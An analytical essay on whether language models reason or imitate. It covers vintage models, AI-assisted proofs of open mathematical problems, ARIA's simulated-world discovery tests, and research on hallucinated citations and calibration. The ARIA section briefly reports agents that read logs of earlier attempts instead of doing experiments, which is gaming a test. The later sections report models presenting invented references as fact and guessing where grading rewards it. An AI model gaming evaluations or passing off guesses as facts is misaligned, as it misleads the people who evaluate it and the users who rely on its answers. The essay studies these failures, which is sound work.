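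The failures so far provide little evidence about whether language models can infer. GPT-1900 is so weak that it would almost certainly fail whether or not larger models can reach new theories from old evidence. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and its failure should hardly change anyone's opinion of larger models. The failure does show that a model can produce plausible pre-1900 physical language without being able to reason reliably about what the words describe.

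The models that could give a more informative result were all trained on text about relativity. Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie in summer 2026, at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. The talkie models in Underwood and colleagues' later comparison still had 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. At talkie's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters. Such a model would be far more capable than any existing vintage model but still well behind the best models of 2026.

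Smaller steps would make better tests than a whole theory. Researchers could give vintage models of several sizes Einstein's elevator thought experiment and ask whether gravity bends light, and by how much. If larger models drew the conclusion more often, the failures of small ones would be evidence about their size more than about language models in general. The angle a model gives would also help detect whether later texts had leaked into its training data. For starlight that grazes the sun, the equivalence of acceleration and gravity gives an angle of about 0.87 arcseconds, while general relativity, the full theory of 1915, gives 1.75. If a model answered 1.75 but couldn't derive it, it most likely got the number from a text written after the cutoff.

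## Do AI proofs and discoveries settle the question?

Developers of a vintage model have to keep later discoveries out of its training data. Open problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down an answer for the model to copy. In 2026 language models solved several open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. Their proofs could still consist of old pieces, so the main question is whether the models recombined known mathematics or reasoned with it.

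### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks until that distance is one unit, it has about 8n pairs. With larger numbers of this kind, Erdős reached

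n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014. If C were 1, the new formula would overtake the old one only when n had more than 10^30 digits, so a computer would not have found the answer by trying out arrangements of points.

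Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create more unit distances. It then showed that suitable systems exist, using results that number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for points in a plane.

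According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, and no extra software guided it through proof strategies. The company had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one person ran the model and two others checked the proof. Outside mathematicians then verified it and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which describes the original proof as completely valid but significantly improved by people.

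### A map that nobody can reverse

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point to another point, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near a point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

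The counterexample, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints from Alpöge's announcement, turns a point (x, y, z) into the point with these coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), which can be checked by hand. It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to both points. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

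A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). This is only a rough check because Claude comes in several versions, but the reply is consistent with the assumption that the answer was not in the training data.

Candidates are easy to check, but there are far too many to try them all. Three polynomials of this size have up to 360 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps to try. Something must have greatly narrowed the choice before any checking began.

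### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about how many prime numbers there are up to a given number n. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title makes fun of the old "stochastic parrots" slogan. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, adding up these probabilities would predict the number of primes up to n. The hypothesis says that the error in this prediction is never much larger than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the prediction is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, while √n is 1,000.

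On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people use several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false one.

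This proof involved much more human guidance than the one about unit distances. Alpöge writes that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting. The argument builds on one by Stepanov, which solves a related problem by counting some solutions more than once. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, but a chain of known transformations called theta lifts could serve as a substitute. Claude proposed making the chain √X lifts long for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says this suggestion in particular will astonish mathematicians, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

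Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. The most famous AI proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. It is also much harder to study, because a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Mathematicians know the proof is correct but can't yet say which of its ideas are new.

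### What a checker adds

Boghossian's distinction between an argument and an inference applies to these proofs because Lean checks that the argument is valid, whatever process produced it. A program that typed random symbols until Lean accepted the result would pass the same check. On the most sceptical reading, an AI prover is a faster version of that program that recombines known techniques and relies on a checker to discard its failed attempts, which are most of them.

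AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with a checker, Lean. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (ypyl, 2026) describes how the model proposes ideas and pieces of a proof, and Lean rejects any that don't follow. The system solved nine open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A basic version, in which the model and Lean took turns, solved the same nine.

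A proof checker such as Lean can only select from what the model proposes. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and at each step only one of ten valid moves leads to the goal. Lean would accept all ten, so it can't show which one to choose. Blind guessing would find the proof about once in 10^200 attempts. A model that chose correctly 95% of the time at each step would find it about once in 28,500. A computer can check 28,500 attempts but not 10^200, so choosing the moves is nearly all of the achievement.

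The choices may themselves come from earlier selection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that a program has checked. A model that works without a checker, as OpenAI's apparently did, may have learned from one during training, though students also learn from marked exercises.

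It matters more whether a failed attempt affects the next one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the unit-distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system passed on partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose new directions. It arrived at the central idea of OpenAI's proof. The researchers knew the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set the task. Still, this looks more like an investigation than a series of independent guesses. To test this, researchers could replace the record of failures with one from a different problem. If the agents then did much worse, rather than just as well, their later attempts would depend on what had gone wrong before.

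### Old ideas in new places

Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, takes a position between these readings. According to 张, he considers the Erdős result a genuine conceptual advance. He thinks the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than using simple brute force. But it still drew together ideas already in the literature, whereas he thinks Einstein's breakthroughs came from places that seemed unconnected to the problem. Bubeck of OpenAI similarly says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

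The history of the problem supports this view. Erdős's grid already linked unit distances to number theory, so the model extended a connection that was 80 years old. But experts had the same connection and the same tools, and most believed the conjecture. The model also had to join the pieces in a way that worked. A model can join two sentences about towns that have no town in common, but this construction would have failed without number systems with the right properties, and the model proved that they exist. It is hard to see how it could have done that unless its steps depended on what supported them. That would be inference in the looser sense, even if every tool was old.

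If using known techniques and discarding failures ruled out inference, hardly any human mathematician would be inferring either. Alpöge writes that as a student he tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in the Riemann hypothesis, and Erdős did not invent the Gaussian integers. In Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Tim Gowers observes that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he does not think any human should get credit for the solution. Mathematicians likewise don't credit a colleague's proof to the people whose techniques it uses.

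There may still be a difference of degree. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, told Scientific American that AI systems can work longer than mathematicians, and in more difficult territory, "without getting overwhelmed". Someone who finds a proof on the tenth attempt has probably chosen each attempt better than a system that needs ten thousand. Published successes don't show how many attempts the model made or how many other problems it failed to solve. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. This makes human guidance an unlikely explanation, but a single prompt can start a very long search.

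### Discovery without a checker

In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A few days later the sociologist Harry Collins published *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an essay against drawing conclusions about science from such results. He argues that computers make discoveries in closed spaces, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data. In the 1980s, people credited a program called BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws, but its data already fitted them, while Kepler had to separate the data from the noise. Collins accepts that some science is nearly closed, including the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize. Elsewhere, scientists have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result. They do this as members of a community that invents new language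 for its problems, and he thinks a language model can't take part in that. Zahavy similarly complains that current puzzles don't require the solver to invent the situation that needs explaining.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than the pace of progress in capabilities. Newsroom America describes evidence of another limit, which is that models do better on tasks a program can check than on open-ended ones. METR, which tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards the Riemann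 proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test".

The gap limits how far anyone can generalise from the proofs, but it doesn't show that they are mimicry. Someone who reasons well about chess may still run a company badly. Reinforcement learning offers a simpler explanation of the gap, since developers can easily reward only what they can check. Collins says he would be satisfied with a machine that mimicked human intelligence well enough, so his argument is more about what machines can do in science than whether they infer. Mimicry remains a better explanation of weak open-ended work, where a model can produce a plausible research plan and no check shows that it is empty.

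### Hidden rules in invented worlds

ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested whether AI systems can discover rules they have never read about. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (ARIA, 2026) describes an agent called Albert and five simulated worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so textbook knowledge could easily mislead a model. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

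Albert consists of several copies of a language model with different jobs. One explores the world with three to six simulated instruments. Another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a third chooses which to pursue, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until the agent submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. These were the results for two of the newest models in the June experiment:

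| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

The last three worlds had some rules that no model worked out. But scores had risen a lot in six months, and the complete successes are hard to explain as copying. Unlike writing a proof, the task also requires the agent to use evidence, because it has to choose experiments and revise its hypotheses when the results come in.

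The scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world. A model with an even chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 per run, but about 3.4 in the best of three. ARIA also did not penalize wrong rules, so a long list of guesses could earn a few points. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

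A useful control would feed Albert instrument readings from a different world. Any rules it still found would be lucky guesses or familiar patterns, and the drop in its score would measure how much it had learned from its experiments. Even a large drop would not answer Collins, because ARIA's designers had already decided what the instruments measure. To test his claim, they could give an agent raw recordings with no objects or events marked, and see whether it came up with categories that made the rules simple.

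## Are invented facts and citations guesses from evidence?

ARIA's agent lost no points for wrong rules, but people are usually less forgiving when a language model makes something up, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper. Even these inventions are defensible under the boldest version of the inference view, which treats a plausible falsehood as a hypothesis about what ought to exist.

### Invented papers as hypotheses

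In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, a November 2025 post on the Hugging Face forum, Khaliq calls invented citations "abductive extrapolation". Khaliq argues that a model recombines what it has read when a field has a large literature, but when the literature is thin, it extends the field's patterns and infers which papers should exist, much as a scientist proposes a theory. On this view, "hallucination", the usual word for a confident falsehood from a language model, obscures what the model is doing.

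In the experiment, language models wrote 800-word essays with citations on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory with thousands of papers, and on grokking, which had about five founding papers in 2024. Some prompts asked for a review of the consensus and others for new ideas. Checkers then looked up the citations. Based on the percentages the post gives for the eight trials, 5 of 54 citations on predictive coding failed the check, compared with 12 of 28 on grokking.

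Models plausibly invent more where they have less training data, but that doesn't show that the inventions are hypotheses. Khaliq planned at least 24 essays and stopped once the pattern looked clear, which tends to make a pattern look stronger than it is. Three models wrote the reviews of grokking, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, so the choice of model may have affected accuracy as much as the subject did.

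The coding is a bigger problem. Coders agreed less about extrapolation than about whether a citation was correct. The post defines extrapolation in one place as proposing a new theoretical idea, but elsewhere it includes implausible references, such as one to an author who never worked in the field, so a careless mistake would be coded the same way as a new idea. In seven of the eight trials, the number of "extrapolated" citations equals the number that failed the check, so the label adds little beyond marking a citation as false.

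The post's examples don't help either. One invented title begins "Grokking: A new perspective", which makes no testable claim. The post's main example is "Niven & Kao 2019". Researchers named Niven and Kao did publish a paper in 2019, and *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) cites it on models that exploit accidental cues in test questions. The model may simply have attached real names to the wrong work.

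The study most needed a control that separates a hypothesis from a plausible-looking string. A simple program could generate references by randomly combining authors, topics and title phrases from real papers, and raters who did not know the source could compare them with the model's. Khaliq instead quotes one model's explanation that its citations "aimed to propose testable ideas", but the model may have come up with that reason afterwards.

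Also, not every part of a full citation can be a hypothesis. A model may be able to infer the subject of a missing paper, because a field's results can make the next question fairly obvious, but the volume and page numbers of a paper that doesn't exist are arbitrary, so the model can't infer them from evidence.

### Why orderly errors fit both views

Khaliq's main argument is that invented citations are too orderly to be noise, since they follow the conventions of a field and cluster by topic. But a model that only imitates citations would also produce orderly ones, because real citations are orderly.

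Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what invented citations look like in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that no database contains, then subtracted the rate at which such mismatches occurred before language models were common. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. When an invented reference named real researchers, those researchers had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

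Both mimicry and careful guessing would lead a model to favour prominent names. On the mimicry view, these names come up easily because they are common in the training data. A careful guesser would favour them because they are more likely to be right. Suppose one researcher wrote 10% of the papers on a topic and twenty others wrote 4.5% each. Someone who knew only a paper's topic and had to say who most likely wrote it would name the first researcher every time, and so credit that person ten times too often.

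They also found that invented references are 12 percentage points less likely than real ones to list a last author who is more senior than the first, which is the usual order in many fields. This is harder to explain as careful guessing, because a guesser who used everything the literature shows about authorship would have kept that order. It looks more like filling the author slots with well-known names.

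Many false references don't propose a new paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one in computing education that had a real title and the right venue, but the listed authors, all prominent in the field, had not written the paper. The study found 30 fabrications of various kinds in 14 papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 false references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The analysis found that 66 were complete fabrications. Even if all 66 were hypotheses, the other 34 would still look like recombination or faulty recall.

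### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation that doesn't depend on how a model arrives at its statements. It concerns a base model, meaning one that has gone through pretraining only, and it assumes training text without errors. They compare making true statements with an easier task, which is to classify a given statement as valid or false. A model can do this by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If half the statements to classify are valid, then

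error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements the model might make. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model is calibrated. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often they really occur.

If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is too low for it to accept any date, so it wrongly rejects every valid statement and has a misclassification rate of 1/2. With one correct date and 364 false ones, the error rate is then at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as for picking a date at random.

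Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a base model will need such a date. Suppose a source produces 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further statements from that source would be about people who haven't appeared yet. A model that matches the source will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it never saw, and nearly all of these will be wrong. This gives a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the people who appear once, who are counted only to estimate how many others are missing.

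The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training statements that appear once. With 100 million birthday statements, s = 20% and perfect calibration, it comes to about 18%. For capital cities, which the training data mention many times, s is close to zero and the bound allows a model to make no errors.

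The theorem covers any learning algorithm, so an ideal reasoner that had to match the same text would make these errors too. Mistakes about birthdays are therefore not evidence that a model only imitates. They are not evidence of inference either, because the theorem applies only when each correct answer is random and independent of the others.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a similar assumption to reach a stronger conclusion. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. More data can't prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is false for derivable gaps. If A is north of B and B is north of C, then "A is north of C" is more likely than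 "C is north of A". So the theorem does not show that going beyond the data must lead to falsehoods when the data support some conclusions over others.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the bound doesn't explain invented references either. A published work tends to appear in many places, such as its author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once. They suggest that the network stores titles poorly compared with a database. If they are right, many invented citations are failures to recall papers that the training data mention, rather than hypotheses about papers missing from the data.

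### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a base model to decline to answer instead of making false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make them because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a birthday guess with a 1/365 chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

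"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores 0, then answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of about −2.99.

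The 2026 paper gives an example of current incentives. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

This explains why models guess, but not how they choose what to guess. A student who bluffs in an exam may work from clues in the question or write the first date that comes to mind, and a correct answer would earn the same mark either way.

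### Can a model tell that it is guessing?

If an invention is a hypothesis, something in the model should distinguish it from a fact the model has learned. The probabilities the model gives its answers could do this. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. However, good calibration is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster can be calibrated without using any information about a particular day's weather, by giving a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

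Kalai and colleagues ran a more practical test on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by telling them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, so they had some indication of which answers were doubtful. But they were badly overconfident, and with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

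Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy for this in *Nature* in 2024. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all mean the same, H is 0. The three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday have an H of 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers. This detects unstable guesses, but a model that gives the same wrong date every time also scores 0.

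*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates confident errors from answers in which a model admits to being unsure. It then divides the confident errors into those that some rewording of the question corrects and those that none does. The paper re-evaluates 14 methods of detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, and finds that the detection methods flagged admissions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Errors that no rewording could correct were the hardest to deal with, and signals from inside the network were more useful for finding them than anything in the output.

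Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues also looked for such signals directly in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men* and another for "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" feature made the smaller model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Strengthening the "familiar" one could make it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player it had previously declined to answer a question about. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known entities suppress a default refusal.

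So whether a model answers can depend on whether it recognises the name, and it can invent an answer when it wrongly treats a name as familiar. This helps explain why models invent facts about obscure people whose names sound familiar. But telling whether a name is familiar is different from having evidence about the person. When the researchers made the model treat Wilson Brown as familiar, they gave it no information about him.

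Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer when such signals are present. They measured how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters favoured starting an answer over starting a refusal. This preference was usually weaker for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. They still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. In a small part of each network, components in earlier layers strengthened the preference for answering, and later ones reduced it too little. A simple program that used the activity of these components to decide when to answer outperformed the models by 12.2 percentage points.

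*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) found a signal of invention in a web-browsing agent's internal activity before the agent produced any output. Given one action that referred to a non-existent part of a page and one valid action, a probe reading that activity would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. As with other probes, the agent may not use this information. These findings make it hard to claim that models have no internal sign of guessing. They also count against treating an invention as a deliberate hypothesis, since the model often presents it as fact despite the sign.

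### Answers that drift towards a default

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that during fine-tuning a model learns a "blind guess" for questions it can't answer. On their account, this guess is whatever answer would minimise the loss across all the unfamiliar training examples, and it doesn't depend on the question.

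To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, the probabilities moved towards 25% for each.

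Rewards worked the same way. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3, so a random choice among four options was worth

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

When declining also cost 3 points, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining cost nothing, it increasingly declined.

This is strong evidence that not every invention is a theory about its subject. In extreme cases, the answer reflects the training examples and hardly responds to the question. But a sensible person without evidence also falls back on what is usual. If the correct answers to a quiz's hard questions are known to be always B or C, a contestant who has no idea should choose one of them. The important test is whether the answer moves away from the default when the question contains a useful clue.

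Some errors look like fixed defaults. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes an internal feature linked to errors in which a model always gives the year as 1993, and another linked to confusing Tesla with Edison. An error like "1993" is systematic, but it doesn't depend on the evidence about the event.

### A test for invented claims

Three results together would show that a model's invented claims are guesses from evidence: the claims change when the relevant evidence changes, they are true more often than matched alternatives, and the model marks them as guesses.

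Researchers could test whether invented citations are guesses from evidence by training two copies of a model on a small field of research. The first copy's data would include papers in which a promising method fails, and the second's would include the same number of papers on an unrelated topic. If the model infers what research should come next, only the first copy should invent follow-up papers that no longer use the method. The names and format of the citations could be the same for both copies.

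Saynova and colleagues tried a simpler version, asking models for facts about people with invented names. A model may say that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. It may also complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows those words, whoever the person is. Saynova and colleagues treat both as unreliable shortcuts, which is fair if the user wants a known fact. But the first answer could be a modest inference from the name, while the second is mimicry. They also found that models relied on different parts of the network for such answers than for memorised facts.

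Researchers can test whether a model's inventions come true by comparing its proposals with papers published later. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on a machine-learning topic and asked for five research ideas. They repeated this for 52 topics at 12 dates, then checked whether the ideas matched papers from roughly the next four months. When the models were given a summary of recent work, at least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a later paper 76% of the time, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

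The smaller model's ideas were broader, and a broad idea matches more papers, so its advantage probably doesn't show that it predicted future research better. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the advantage came from breadth. Some of the later papers may also have been in the models' training data. A fair comparison would need equally broad ideas generated by a program that combines common topics and methods at random. Without that baseline, nobody can judge how impressive 76% is.

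Asking which of two ideas works better removes much of this problem, because each idea is the alternative to the other. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports tests on 1,585 pairs of ideas, each with at least one idea newer than the model's training data, and on 35 unpublished ideas, which rules out most leakage. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and reports that models with only 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on past results, beat frontier models. The fine-tuned models also did fairly well on subjects outside their training field, so they had probably learned something more general than which methods were popular.

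Models can predict numerical results too. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 estimated 79 newly reported benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments, before search engines had indexed the papers. With web search, its average error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score. Some of this accuracy may come from knowing which benchmarks are hard, but the predictions also depended on the descriptions. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) cites work in which theories drawn from the literature predicted later results better than a model's stored knowledge alone, which suggests that better evidence leads to better predictions.

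These studies make it plausible that a model can form a useful hypothesis about research it has never seen, but in all of them someone asked the model for a prediction. An invented citation answers a request for a source and presents the paper as already published. Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes the two tasks by asking it for two lists, one of papers that exist and one of papers that somebody ought to write. If the model infers what is missing, it should put most of its invented papers in the second list. Khaliq did something related by warning in half the prompts that someone would verify the citations, but the results don't separate the essays written with that warning from those written without it.
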